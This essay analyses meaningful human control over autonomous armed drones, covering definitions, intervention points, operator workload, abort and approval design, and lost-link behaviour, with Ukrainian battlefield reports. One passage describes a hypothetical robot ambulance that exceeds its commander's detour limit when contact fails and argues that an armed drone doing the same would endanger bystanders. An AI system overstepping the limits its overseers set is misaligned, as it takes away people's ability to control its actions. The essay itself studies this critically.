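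Tracking also has to affect what the system does. If the screen correctly shows children and the drone flies on regardless, the system has tracked the facts but not the reasons. Those reasons may belong to the operator, a commander, a designer or a legislator, and the definition leaves open the moral question of whose are relevant. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept remains relatively vague and contested in law. Under the philosophical definition, part of that dispute becomes a disagreement about what counts as "relevant".

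The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to drive safely when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. A commander's responsibility can likewise trace back to the launch, even if he can do nothing afterward. The same person has to meet both halves of the condition, which is harder than it sounds. For example, the programmers may know the software's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software because they were poorly trained. Nobody then meets the condition, even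 though everyone means well. This is one way the responsibility gap arises.

Tracing therefore gives people duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners whose collision-avoidance systems steer them apart in an emergency. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to, and designers should make that check possible. If a weapon's makers will not tell its users how often it mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, they make it hard for any user to meet the first half of the condition.

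Meaningful control on this account doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions, since the system does what its user wants and the user is plainly to blame. Their claim about tracing is convincing, but their claim about tracking fits poorly with their own definition, which requires the system to respond to relevant *moral* reasons. The wish to win at any cost is hardly a moral reason, so it would be better to say that the attack is fully traceable to the commander but that the system responds to the wrong reasons.

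### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing tell an engineer what to achieve without saying how. A group at Delft that includes van den Hoven tried to narrow the distance. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties of a system under such control:

1. It has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays inside that domain.
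2. The people and the software have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of what is going on.
3. The responsibility that a person bears is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends the car industry's idea of an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which an automated car can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral domain, the conditions in which a system *ought* to function. A hammer can drive a nail or injure a person, but only driving nails belongs in its moral domain. For the example drone, wind and visibility would define the technical domain. The moral domain would also exclude a road full of refugees, even if the drone could clearly detect tanks among them.

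An armoured ambulance shows why the second property matters. The drone's software may classify it as an armoured vehicle, which puts it within the target profile. But the commander who authorised attacks on "armoured vehicles" meant enemy fighting vehicles, and the law protects the ambulance. The operator will see no warning of this mismatch on the screen unless a designer has looked for such cases. The third property rules out blaming an operator who had seven seconds and a blurred picture for a decision that required more time and a clearer view. The fourth depends partly on records, but a record that an operator pressed a button is not enough unless the operator knew what pressing it meant.

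The group developed these properties by brainstorming, sorting the ideas into themes, and applying them to automated cars and hiring software, but not to weapons. They are best used as a list of things to ask about a design, not as findings about what works. The third and fourth cover things that a purely technical specification would probably miss.

### Two cases

Applying these accounts to the same cases makes their differences clearer. In the first case, the example drone works in approval mode, so it is formally a semi-autonomous weapon. A tone sounds, the word "approve" appears, and the operator has orders to press it within five seconds. The screen shows no picture, map, or reason for choosing this vehicle.

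In the second case, a commander limits the drone to armoured vehicles in a 100-metre-wide strip along one kilometre of road, for two minutes. A reconnaissance crew has watched the road until the two minutes begin and has seen no civilians. The commander knows the drone well from training. Once launched, the drone picks its own target and nobody can recall it.

| Account | Operator approves on cue | Commander sets tight limits, no recall |
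|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Not meaningful: action without information | Probably meaningful: informed launch of one attack, though nobody knows which vehicle it will hit |
| Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Not meaningful: no awareness and no time to deliberate | Not meaningful: nobody can call off the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Not meaningful: the light-bulb case | Meaningful, if the testing and training were sound |
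| SIPRI and ICRC | Supervision in name only, so everything rests on the other two types of control | Strong limits on target and environment, no supervision |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The operator adds nothing, but someone else may have control | Meaningful, if the limits exclude what the drone cannot handle |

Nobody defends the operator's button, but the Delft philosophers' reason for dismissing it could leave the operator unfairly blamed. Because they look at the whole system, the drone might still be under meaningful human control if the people who set its limits understood it and accepted responsibility. The button would add nothing to that control, yet an army could truthfully say that the system was under control and still blame the operator when the drone hit a bus. The third of the four properties rules this out, because the operator's share of responsibility would have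 to be close to nothing.

The accounts disagree about the commander, mainly over recall. Recall is valuable because facts can change after launch, so its importance should depend on how much they can change. A car at 60 km/h covers two kilometres in two minutes. If the reconnaissance crew has checked the road for two kilometres beyond each end of the strip, no car coming along it at that sped from outside the checked stretch can reach the strip before the drone's two minutes run out. Over the original 30 minutes, the same car could come from 30 kilometres away, and no commander can vouch for that much road. The restricted authorisation also covers a smaller area, 0.1 square kilometres instead of 25. Multiplying area by minutes gives a crude measure of the room for surprises, which falls from 750 under the original authorisation to 0.2 under the restricted one, a factor of 3,750.

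A fixed demand for recall is therefore too strict for the two-minute drone, while a definition that never demands recall is too lax for the 30-minute one. Tracking handles this difference best. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to achieve it by simplifying the machine's surroundings as well as by improving the machine. For example, a city can give automated cars their own lanes to keep them away from cyclists. Tight limits have a similar effect, but they don't protect a tank crewman who climbs out with his hands up in the second minute. On any account that takes his surrender seriously, someone has to decide before the launch whether that risk is acceptable.

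### Control, judgment or command

Both cases assume that only one person's control matters. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military law, has objected that in practice control is spread over the whole targeting process. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the same difficulty with a squad storming a building. A senior commander writes the rules of engagement, a local commander orders the raid, and a soldier has a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may all have examined the target before the pilot takes off. The pilot may have had no part in choosing it, so a review of only the final step would miss most of the human decisions.

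This describes armed forces well, but some writers draw a stronger conclusion from it. Mark Roorda, a lawyer, argues that if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures properly, an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control even with nobody involved at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space, but they deny that a procedure guarantees it. A general would have to understand, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether the staff could switch it off in time. An official duty to assess all this does not make anyone able to do it. Spreading control among many people also makes it easier for each to assume that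 somebody else did the checking, which is why tracing requires at least one person who actually understands these things.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Directive 3000.09 has used since 2012. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that Washington criticises "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. But "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful", and Article 36 has itself listed it among the words that would express much the same idea. "Judgment" and "control" differ more. A pilot who fires a missile beyond visual range exercises judgment when he fires but may have no control afterwards, so a requirement for "judgment" allows weapons that nobody can call back.

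The American wording has been hard to understand too. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022, quotes a colonel and a four-star general who wrongly believed that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision. The details around the phrase make the directive usable: realistic tests, limits on operating time, training, and rules for the operator's interface. Horowitz, who had tried to define the rival term in 2015, was by 2022 the Pentagon official in charge of updating the directive, and his three components would fit under either term.

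In a newer proposal, *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop "control" altogether. They argue that control suits machines that need close direction, but that it wastes the speed of more autonomous ones and depends on radio links that an enemy will jam. Their model is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. The commander states an intent, which covers the purpose, method and desired end of the operation, and sets limits on risk. The machine then acts on its own within that intent and those limits. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, but her model was instructions written in advance, like those that patients leave for their doctors.

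Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a hypothetical robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to consult him if a change would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway because its orders were to save a life and avoid delay. The commander approves when he hears of it.

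The decision is sensible for an ambulance because exceeding the limit served the person the mission was meant to protect, but the example makes the case for command look easier than it is. An armed drone that exceeded its limits to fulfil its commander's intent might strike a vehicle just outside the permitted stretch of road, where nobody had checked for civilians. The commander in the second case does well under most accounts of meaningful control because the drone has no discretion about the limits. If "command" means that people set firm boundaries and leave the machine free inside them, it adds little to Horowitz and Scharre or to the tracking condition. Allowing the machine to reinterpret those boundaries when contact fails would remove the protection they give bystanders.

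Mission command also depends on what subordinates are like. Officers give them latitude because they trust them and share their training and sense of purpose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only with qualifications. They argue that a commander can still have justified confidence in a machine without trusting it in the human sense, and that a chain of human decisions always leads to its use. That is true, but tracing requires a person who understood the system, and a chain of decisions can exist without one.

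### Is the phrase too vague to build to?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", one that appears to settle the problem while everyone means something different by it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report other criticisms, that it ignores the operational context and gives designers no concrete guidance. These criticisms are fair when applied to the phrase alone, because an engineer told only to ensure meaningful human control could deliver the operator's button from the first case and claim to have met the requirement.

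One reply is that a loose phrase can be useful early in a negotiation. Liu and Xu see "meaningful human control" as common ground for supporters and critics of autonomous technology, who still have to settle how to achieve such control. The law of war already relies on open terms such as "excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions, which commanders apply and courts judge. The comparison helps less with design, because a court can decide afterwards whether a precaution was feasible, but a drone's maker has to decide in advance whether to include a receiver for a stop command.

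So the better reply is to define the phrase in terms that someone can check. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, set out to do this, beginning with training and design. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging a system by time, geography and discernment. The two-minute drone does well on time and geography, but its discernment would depend on whether it can tell an armoured ambulance from a fighting vehicle. Combined with the requirements for information and training, these criteria are specific enough to start designing from. Governments and commanders still have to choose how many minutes, how much road and what error rate to allow, because engineers can't derive those numbers from the word "meaningful". The UN experts' current wording, "context-appropriate human judgment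 and control", leaves them the same choice.

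## Where can an operator step in, and how is that built?

Before a drone takes off, a commander sets the time window and stretch of road for its mission, and the operator's later decisions have to stay within those limits. On a mission like the example drone's, the commander and operator can intervene at six points: planning, launch, target nomination, approval or veto, abort in flight, and review afterwards. Drawing on earlier definitions of meaningful human control, Hepworth and colleagues say a person should be able to intervene in a running system in three ways: changing its settings, switching it off, or keeping it from attacking a particular target. These interventions are of little use unless the person has enough time to understand the information the system provides.

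The operator also needs to see what the system is doing. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats the power to review and the power to intervene as inseparable, and reviewing as a precondition of continuous control. His examples are civilian, but the same reasoning applies to military systems. A drone operator has no reason to press stop without seeing what the drone is about to attack, and needs a stop button to act on what they see.

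| Intervention point | What the person needs to see | What the person can do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Map, protected sites, civilian movements, the software's error rates | Set the target profile, area and duration | No mission, unless the software fills in old settings |
| Launch | The limits as loaded, a fresh report from the area, the state of the link | Launch, delay or change the limits | The drone stays on the ground |
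| Nomination | The picture, the software's label, people nearby | Look closer, correct the label or discard the target | The nomination goes forward unexamined |
| Approval or veto | All of that, which mode applies, and the time left | Say yes or no | Approval mode: no attack. Veto mode: attack |
| Abort | Live picture, and how long a stop will still work | Call off the attack | The attack goes ahead |
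| Review | Recordings, including what the operator's screen showed | Change settings, retrain people or software, suspend use | The same fault flies again |

### Before the drone takes off

Commanders have the most time to think during planning, so they should make the hardest judgements then, such as how much harm to bystanders the attack could justify. A good planning screen shows the commander where the hospitals are, when civilians use the road, and how often the software mistakes other vehicles for armoured ones on similar terrain. The commander can then leave a village out of the search area, or shorten the flight to end before the market opens.

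If no one acts at this stage, there should be no mission. That holds when the planning software starts with blank fields that someone has to fill in. But if the software carries over yesterday's mission area, an officer who leaves that field unchanged has authorised attacks in a place that nobody chose for today.

At launch, the operator checks that the drone has loaded the limits in the orders and that the facts behind the orders still hold. With a fire-and-forget missile, launch is the last point at which the operator can intervene. The Department of Defense still classes some of these missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in view are ones an operator has selected.

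### From nomination to impact

In flight, the example drone's software finds something that matches the target profile and nominates it as a target. The operator needs to see the picture as well as the label, because an ambulance may be correctly labelled "armoured vehicle". It also helps to see what else the vehicle might be, where it is within the permitted area, and who is standing near it.

When the drone is far away, the operator has more time to study the image but can see less detail in it. Suppose the drone's camera has a 10-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 1,500 metres, the image covers a strip about 260 metres across, so a seven-metre vehicle is about 50 pixels long and a red cross one metre wide is about seven pixels wide. At 500 metres, the cross is 22 pixels wide and much easier to recognise, but the drone is only 18 seconds from impact.

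A single approval at long range is therefore a weak safeguard. It would be better to treat the first approval as permission to approach, and to require a second once the picture is clear enough to identify the vehicle. An approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. In the case of the tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives, Just Security points out that if the drones then broke the law, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible. Requiring a new approval would reduce that doubt, because someone would have decided about the scattered tanks.

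The approval or veto screen has to make clear whether the drone needs permission to strike or will strike unless the operator objects. An operator who wrongly believes it needs permission will let it strike just by taking time to think.

The abort control lets the operator respond to anything that changes after that. The Pentagon defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement even when the weapon has failed. A stop command that ran through the failed software would not meet this definition, so the abort needs a separate path. After an abort, the drone must return to circling at a safe height or, if it cannot, go to a patch of empty ground chosen during planning.

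Review after the mission is the slowest intervention point, but it affects every later flight. Herrmann recommends that the system record each intervention and that people note their reasons. Many similar interventions are a sign that the system needs changing. If operators keep rejecting tractors that the system has marked as targets, the remedy is to fix the software or the target profile, because a tired operator will eventually fail to reject one. Herrmann also expects many employees to reject a machine's output only if their organisation protects them for doing so. In a drone unit, a commander who counts hits but not well-judged refusals would discourage operators from using the controls they have for intervening.

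### What the Pentagon requires of the interface

Under Directive 3000.09, the purpose of the operator's interface is to enable "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". The directive therefore requires a clear division of tasks between operator and system, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The example drone's screen could show the операtor the message "will attack in 40 seconds unless you stop it". The operator would also see the mode, the time left and the age of the picture, and might be able to turn off automatic attack while leaving the camera and navigation running.

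Read literally, these requirements cover the weapon more than the target. A screen with an "approve" button, a status light and an off switch, but no picture of the vehicle, could arguably satisfy all three. It would fail the purpose stated above them, so a reviewer would have grounds to reject it. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. This requirement helps with review after a strike but doesn't specify what an operator must see before one.

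Its rule about limits is stronger. Testing and training must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator "before continuing". An autonomous weapon that needs no permission inside its limits must therefore act as if it were in approval mode once it can no longer keep to them, and stop the attack if the operator does not reply. If the example drone's target drives out of the square, or the 30 minutes run out during the approach, the drone must break off or ask. The rule works well for time and distance, which a drone can measure, but less well for a constraint such as "no civilians on the road", because a drone that fails to detect the civilians will not register that it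 has reached a limit.

The directive does not require an abort control on every weapon. But it applies the Pentagon's principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A fire-and-forget missile with AI in its seeker seems to fall under both the definition that permits it and this principle, which it might not meet. The directive doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

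The directive also doesn't say how many seconds an operator must have or how many weapons one person may supervise. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the environment. That is a fair reason not to set universal numbers, but each weapon still needs its own, and an updated directive could require them to be stated. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the current revision, also calls for annual reviews. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the 90 days ended on 3 September.

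### Kinds of intervention

An off switch is only one way to intervene, and often a clumsy one. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, which then carries on as before. An emergency stop ends the process, and restarting it can be slow and expensive, so people tend to avoid pressing the button. Drone operators could be reluctant too. If every abort destroys the drone, an operator who is 70 per cent sure that something is wrong has a reason to hesitate. That reason is weaker if an abort sends the drone back to circling, because a mistaken abort then wastes perhaps a minute.

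Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, mainly how much planning they need. The last column below extends his scheme to the example drone.

| Level | Intervention | Civilian example | Example drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the system or reject its proposal | Automatic parking waits while children pass | Hold off while an ambulance passes |
| 2 | Take over, or change one decision | The driver steers past a construction site | Fly the drone by hand |
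| 3 | Change data, limits or rules for the present case | The car slows down through fine scenery | Shrink the permitted area for this flight |
| 4 | Change them to find out what happens | Raise an alarm's threshold to see if false alarms stop | Try a new target profile, in simulation only |
| 5 | Change them for a future period or type of case | Reduce garden watering for some days | Exclude a road at hours when families use it |
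| 6 | Act on several linked systems and allow for side effects | Delay several appliances until the sun is out | Withdraw one drone and check what the others will attack |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, not from experiments, and he knows of no complete interface built on them. They are still useful for deciding when an operator should have each control. In the last minute before an attack, an operator has time to pause or reject it and, with enough skill and a good link, to take over. Redrawing the permitted area or working out how four drones will affect one another takes longer, so those tasks belong in planning or in a quiet part of the flight.

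One feature of the scheme, an override that expires by itself, would be dangerous in a weapon. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their emergency braking near motorway entrances, where merging cars set it off, and then forget to switch it on again. He suggests a button that suspends the braking for a set time and then restores it automatically. This is sensible for a brake because automatic braking protects people, but an armed drone's automatic function kills them. If an operator paused an attack because a family was crossing the road, and the attack resumed by itself after 30 seconds, the family could be killed because the operator was slow to respond. A paused attack should resume only when someone orders it to.

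### The time budget

How much an operator can do at the last two intervention points in flight depends on the seconds available. Suppose that the example drone reports a target 1,500 metres ahead and flies straight at it. At 28 metres a second it arrives in about 54 seconds. Three things use up part of that time, and all three figures are assumptions chosen for the example:

- 2 seconds of signal delay, one for the picture to reach the operator and one for the command to reach the drone;
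- 5 seconds for the operator to notice the report;
- 3 seconds for the drone to turn away.

The time left for judgement is the distance divided by the speed, minus these losses:

1,500 / 28 − (2 + 5 + 3) ≈ 54 − 10 = 44 seconds

If four drones report at the same moment and one operator handles them all, each gets 11 seconds. Even that is generous, because it counts the time for noticing only once. If the operator needs another 5 seconds to take in each new scene, the share falls to about 7 seconds. The distance at which the drone reports matters more than any of the assumed delays:

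| Distance at report | Time to impact | Left to judge one vehicle | Left for each of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 54 s | 44 s | 11 s |
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 26 s | 6 s |
| 500 m | 18 s | 8 s | 2 s |
| 280 m | 10 s | 0 s | 0 s |

The last chance to stop the attack also comes earlier than it appears to, because delay and turning together take 5 seconds. An abort works only if the operator presses it while the screen still shows the drone at least 140 metres from the target. The screen should count down to the last moment an abort can work, since a countdown to impact would overstate the time left to act by 5 seconds.

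The crewman raised his hands seven seconds before impact. Delay and turning needed five of those seconds, so the operator had two in which to see the gesture, understand it and press stop.

### What silence means

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to judge one vehicle properly. If four drones report at once from 1,500 metres, the operator has time to judge only two vehicles in the 44 seconds available. The other two survive in approval mode, whatever they are, but in veto mode the drones attack them without anyone having looked at them.

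Suppose there are 100 groups of four nominations, and one nomination in 20 is something the drones must not attack, such as a bus or an ambulance. The operator never examines 200 of the 400 nominations. In approval mode, about 190 armoured vehicles escape because nobody had time to approve the attacks. In veto mode, the drones hit those 190, along with about ten vehicles they should have spared. An army may be reluctant to let 190 enemy vehicles escape to avoid ten mistakes, but it should make that choice openly when it sets the mode, instead of letting the outcome depend on the operator's workload.

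Approval mode also lets a designer relax the deadline. A drone waiting for permission can circle until the operator is free instead of continuing toward the target. Each minute of circling uses one of the example drone's 30 minutes. In veto mode, the designer can relax the deadline by starting the countdown only once the nomination has appeared on the operator's screen, and by pausing it while the operator is busy with another drone.

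Like Hepworth and colleagues, the revised American targeting doctrine treats speed as a reason to give machines more freedom. According to NDTV, it anticipates that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That argument is persuasive for missiles that are seconds from a ship. But for a drone that spends half an hour looking for vehicles, 20 seconds of judgement is about 1 per cent of the flight. Time becomes scarce mainly because of a staffing decision to have one person watch several drones.

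### How many drones for one operator?

Armed forces have strong reasons to increase the number of machines each operator controls. The Ukrainian crews that need three to six people for each drone are expensive, and Just Security quotes Anduril describing "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Hepworth and colleagues list a higher ratio of robots to people as one of the changes that give the machines more freedom of action.

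A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how many drones one operator can supervise. If each drone nominates a target every five minutes on average, and the operator needs 5 seconds to notice each nomination and 20 to judge it, then each drone takes up 25 of every 300 seconds, or a twelfth of the operator's time. Twelve drones would leave no time for a second look or a break.

The safe number is far lower because nominations don't arrive at even intervals. With four drones, the operator is busy only a third of the time, but if nominations arrive at random, roughly one in four comes while the operator is dealing with another drone. Nominations will often be more tightly clustered than that, because drones searching the same area tend to find the same convoy. All four may report within seconds of one another after 20 minutes of nothing. If the limit has to hold in that case, the 44-second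 budget allows at most two drones per operator. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to take in the second scene, it allows only one, because two nominations at 20 seconds each plus those 5 seconds take 45.

An average workload over a whole shift would hide this problem, so a limit on drones per operator should be based on the largest number of nominations that could arrive at once. Designers can also keep the workload manageable by having the drones search separate areas, queue their nominations, or pass them to a second operator when the first is busy. A fixed ratio is easier to inspect, but queueing makes better use of operators' time, provided that each drone holds fire while its nomination waits.

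### A second person, a pause and a stop command

Requiring two people to approve each attack prevents fewer mistakes when both look at the same blurred picture with the same label, because they will tend to miss the same things. Suppose each person misses ten out of a hundred wrongly nominated vehicles. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about one of the hundred. But if the picture doesn't show what is wrong in six of the first person's ten misses, the second person will miss those six too, and the two together will miss about six. A second person helps much more with a different source of information, such as another drone's camera. Herrmann mentions a cheaper measure, having people reach their own decision before they see the machine's. In a drone unit, the second person could see the vehicle without the software's label. This should also reduce automation bias, the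 tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Requiring two people to approve an attack takes more time or more staff. If they check one after the other, at 20 seconds each, they use 40 of the 44 seconds on a single vehicle. If they check at the same time, the unit needs twice as many people for the same number of drones. The rule should apply only to attacking. Either person should be able to stop the drone alone, because requiring both to agree would slow an abort when speed protects bystanders.

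An enforced pause keeps the approve button inactive until the picture has been on the screen for some seconds, which prevents an operator from approving by reflex. With one drone, a 10-second pause fits easily into the 44 seconds available. With four drones, the pauses take up 40 of those seconds, and if each pause is longer than 11 seconds, the operator cannot deal with all four in time. Targets can also move during the pause. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds, and may have driven under trees or in among houses. Nor does a pause ensure that the operator studies the picture, since they can spend the time looking at another screen.

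An abort control brings a different risk, because an enemy who could imitate the stop command could protect a tank column from every drone sent against it. The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Designers can also limit the command to ending an attack, so that an enemy who forges it can waste a drone but can't choose a new target or start an attack. Approvals need stronger protection than stop commands because a forged approval could kill civilians.

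Enemies can also exploit the operator's judgement, for example by painting a red cross on a tank. The law of war forbids this, but a unit that has lost drones to the trick may start to ignore red crosses. The abort is still worth including despite these risks, because an army can replace a drone that someone tricked into turning away. Jamming is a harder problem than forgery because an enemy who blocks the radio link does not need to imitate any command, and the operator's yes, no and stop all fail together. The result then depends on what the designers programmed the drone to do when it receives no commands.

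## What happens when the link to the drone is lost?

A drone's lost-link behaviour is what its designers programmed it to do when contact with its operator fails. Contact tends to fail as the drone nears its target. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one, and armies put jammers next to the things they want to protect. Radio signals weaken with roughly the square of distance, so a drone that moves from 5 km to within 500 m of a jammer receives the jammer's signal about 100 times more strongly, while its operator's signal gets no stronger. Hills and buildings also block the operator's signal as the drone descends. The operator therefore tends to lose control just when the camera is close enough to show an ambulance's red cross and the people beside the vehicle are in most danger.

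Commands and video travel in opposite directions and can fail separately. An operator may still receive clear video after the drone has stopped receiving commands, and could watch a crewman raise his hands without being able to call off the attack.

### Software that follows a target

Most drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when the link fails, according to CSIS. That gave both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to let software finish the attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described the usual method to Business Insider, as relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. A person finds and marks a target on the video, and the drone's camera and guidance software then follow it, correcting the drone's course. If jamming cuts the video or the commands, the drone continues to the marked target. Soldiers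 call this "target lock", and Zhluktenko says many Ukrainian drones have it.

A drone can also lose its link without being jammed. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can swing the antenna away from the satellite. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a target-lock module that fits several models of drone. El HuffPost says only that the software takes over in the last seconds of flight, so the 500 metres given by Mother Jones presumably varies with the drone and the jamming.

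Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, who have an interest in stressing that a person chooses the target. But the accounts agree on how the method works and name the products, so there is little reason to doubt that target lock is widely used.

Software that is following a target can end up choosing one. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes software that finds a target again after losing it. If a person marks a truck that then drives behind a barn, and two trucks come out, the software has to pick one, and the earlier mark doesn't show which one the person chose.

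### Software that chooses a target

Zhluktenko says every system now on the battlefield "largely" keeps a human in the loop. Other Ukrainian accounts suggest some drones can operate without one. LB.ua reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade use the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its software can distinguish a particular target from a database, lock on to it and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot. An expert quoted by UNN says AI that selects and recognises targets appears in practically every video of Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russian logistics.

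It is unclear whether operators or software chose all the targets in Operation Spiderweb, which is usually cited as an example of software carrying out a human's choice. Just Security reports that operators had picked the final targets. But according to Ukraine's account, as reported by UNIAN, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. If an operator had already selected those aircraft, or that row of aircraft, the software only carried out the operator's choice, but if the operator had selected only the airfield, the software chose which plane to hit.

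The most serious claim concerns a Russian Molniya drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had used AI to choose its target by itself. The report appears in the introduction to an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance for drones. Wreckage can show that a drone carried software able to choose a target. To show that the software chose this petrol station, investigators would need something like a recovered log, or proof that the drone had no working link to a pilot. Until someone publishes such evidence, the claim that the drone chose its target is a credible allegation.

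There is good evidence that both sides have drones that can choose targets, and there are several reports that they have used them, including the Russian V2U. There is no reliable public count of such strikes.

### How a decision ages

If the link to the example drone drops 500 metres from the target, the drone flies without its operator for about 18 seconds. In that time, a person can walk 25 metres and a car at 50 km/h can travel about 250 metres. The operator approved an attack on the scene in the last clear picture, but that scene may have changed by the time the drone explodes.

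| Distance at last clear picture | Age of the decision at impact | A walker covers | A car at 50 km/h covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 7 s | 10 m | 100 m |
| 500 m | 18 s | 25 m | 250 m |
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 50 m | 500 m |
| 1,500 m | 54 s | 75 m | 740 m |

If the explosion is dangerous within 15 metres, the operator has to consider everyone within 40 metres of the vehicle, because any of them could walk into the danger area before impact. That is about 5,000 square metres, compared with about 700 for the danger area itself. A driver 265 metres from the vehicle could also reach the danger area in that time.

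The example drone's camera can barely cover the walkers and cannot cover the driver. From 500 metres, its 10-degree view shows about 44 metres on each side of the vehicle. Looking from farther away doesn't help, because each extra 100 metres of distance widens the view by about 9 metres on each side but gives the car time to travel another 50. A camera with a view narrow enough to identify an ambulance therefore can't rule out traffic, so someone else has to watch the road, perhaps through a second drone higher up.

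Jamming often spoils the picture before it cuts the link. If the image broke up at 700 metres and contact failed at 500, the decision will be 25 seconds old at impact. In that time the car could have driven almost 350 metres, and the blast could reach it from further away still. The drone should measure the age of a decision from the last clear picture, so its software has to record when that was.

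These numbers give a rough limit on how long the drone may fly alone:

T = (r − b) / v

Here r is the radius around the target that the operator has seen to be empty, b is the danger radius of the explosion, and v is the speed of anyone who might arrive. If b is 15 metres, then with 40 metres of empty ground and people on foot at 1.4 metres a second, T is 25 / 1.4, or about 18 seconds. With 100 metres of empty road and cars at 50 km/h, T is 85 / 13.9, or about 6 seconds, so the drone could fly only its last 170 metres without the link. An approval could include such a limit and lapse if the link failed any earlier.

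The formula deals with people who approach the target, but the target can move too. At 40 km/h an armoured vehicle covers 200 metres in 18 seconds, which may take it from an open field into a village street. A drone using target lock would follow it there, although the operator had checked only the field. A drone that flew to the vehicle's last known position would avoid the village, but might hit a tractor that had since stopped there. It seems better to design the drone to follow the vehicle and break off if the vehicle leaves the area the operator has checked.

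Artillery shells can take longer than 18 seconds to land, so the delay alone is a weak objection to target lock. The objection is stronger if the operator approved the attack expecting a closer look later. If the first approval, given from 1,500 metres, was meant only to let the drone approach, it must not become permission to kill just because a jammer prevented the second approval.

### Return, wait, land, continue or search

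Designers can choose among at least five lost-link behaviours. The table compares them for a drone like the example, assuming the software works as intended.

| Behaviour | Who is protected | Who is exposed | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | People near the target | The drone's own crew, if it comes back armed or the enemy follows it | A missed attack; needs enough battery for the way back |
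| Loiter | People near the target, for as long as it waits | People below, if it is shot down or its battery runs out | Time, and a drone that air defences can hit |
| Land or disarm | People near the target, from a deliberate strike | Whoever is underneath, or finds the explosives later | The drone, and perhaps its technology |
| Continue to the chosen target | The attacker's troops; civilians elsewhere | People who have reached the target since the last clear picture; a crew trying to surrender | Lowest, though decoys and lost tracking waste some drones |
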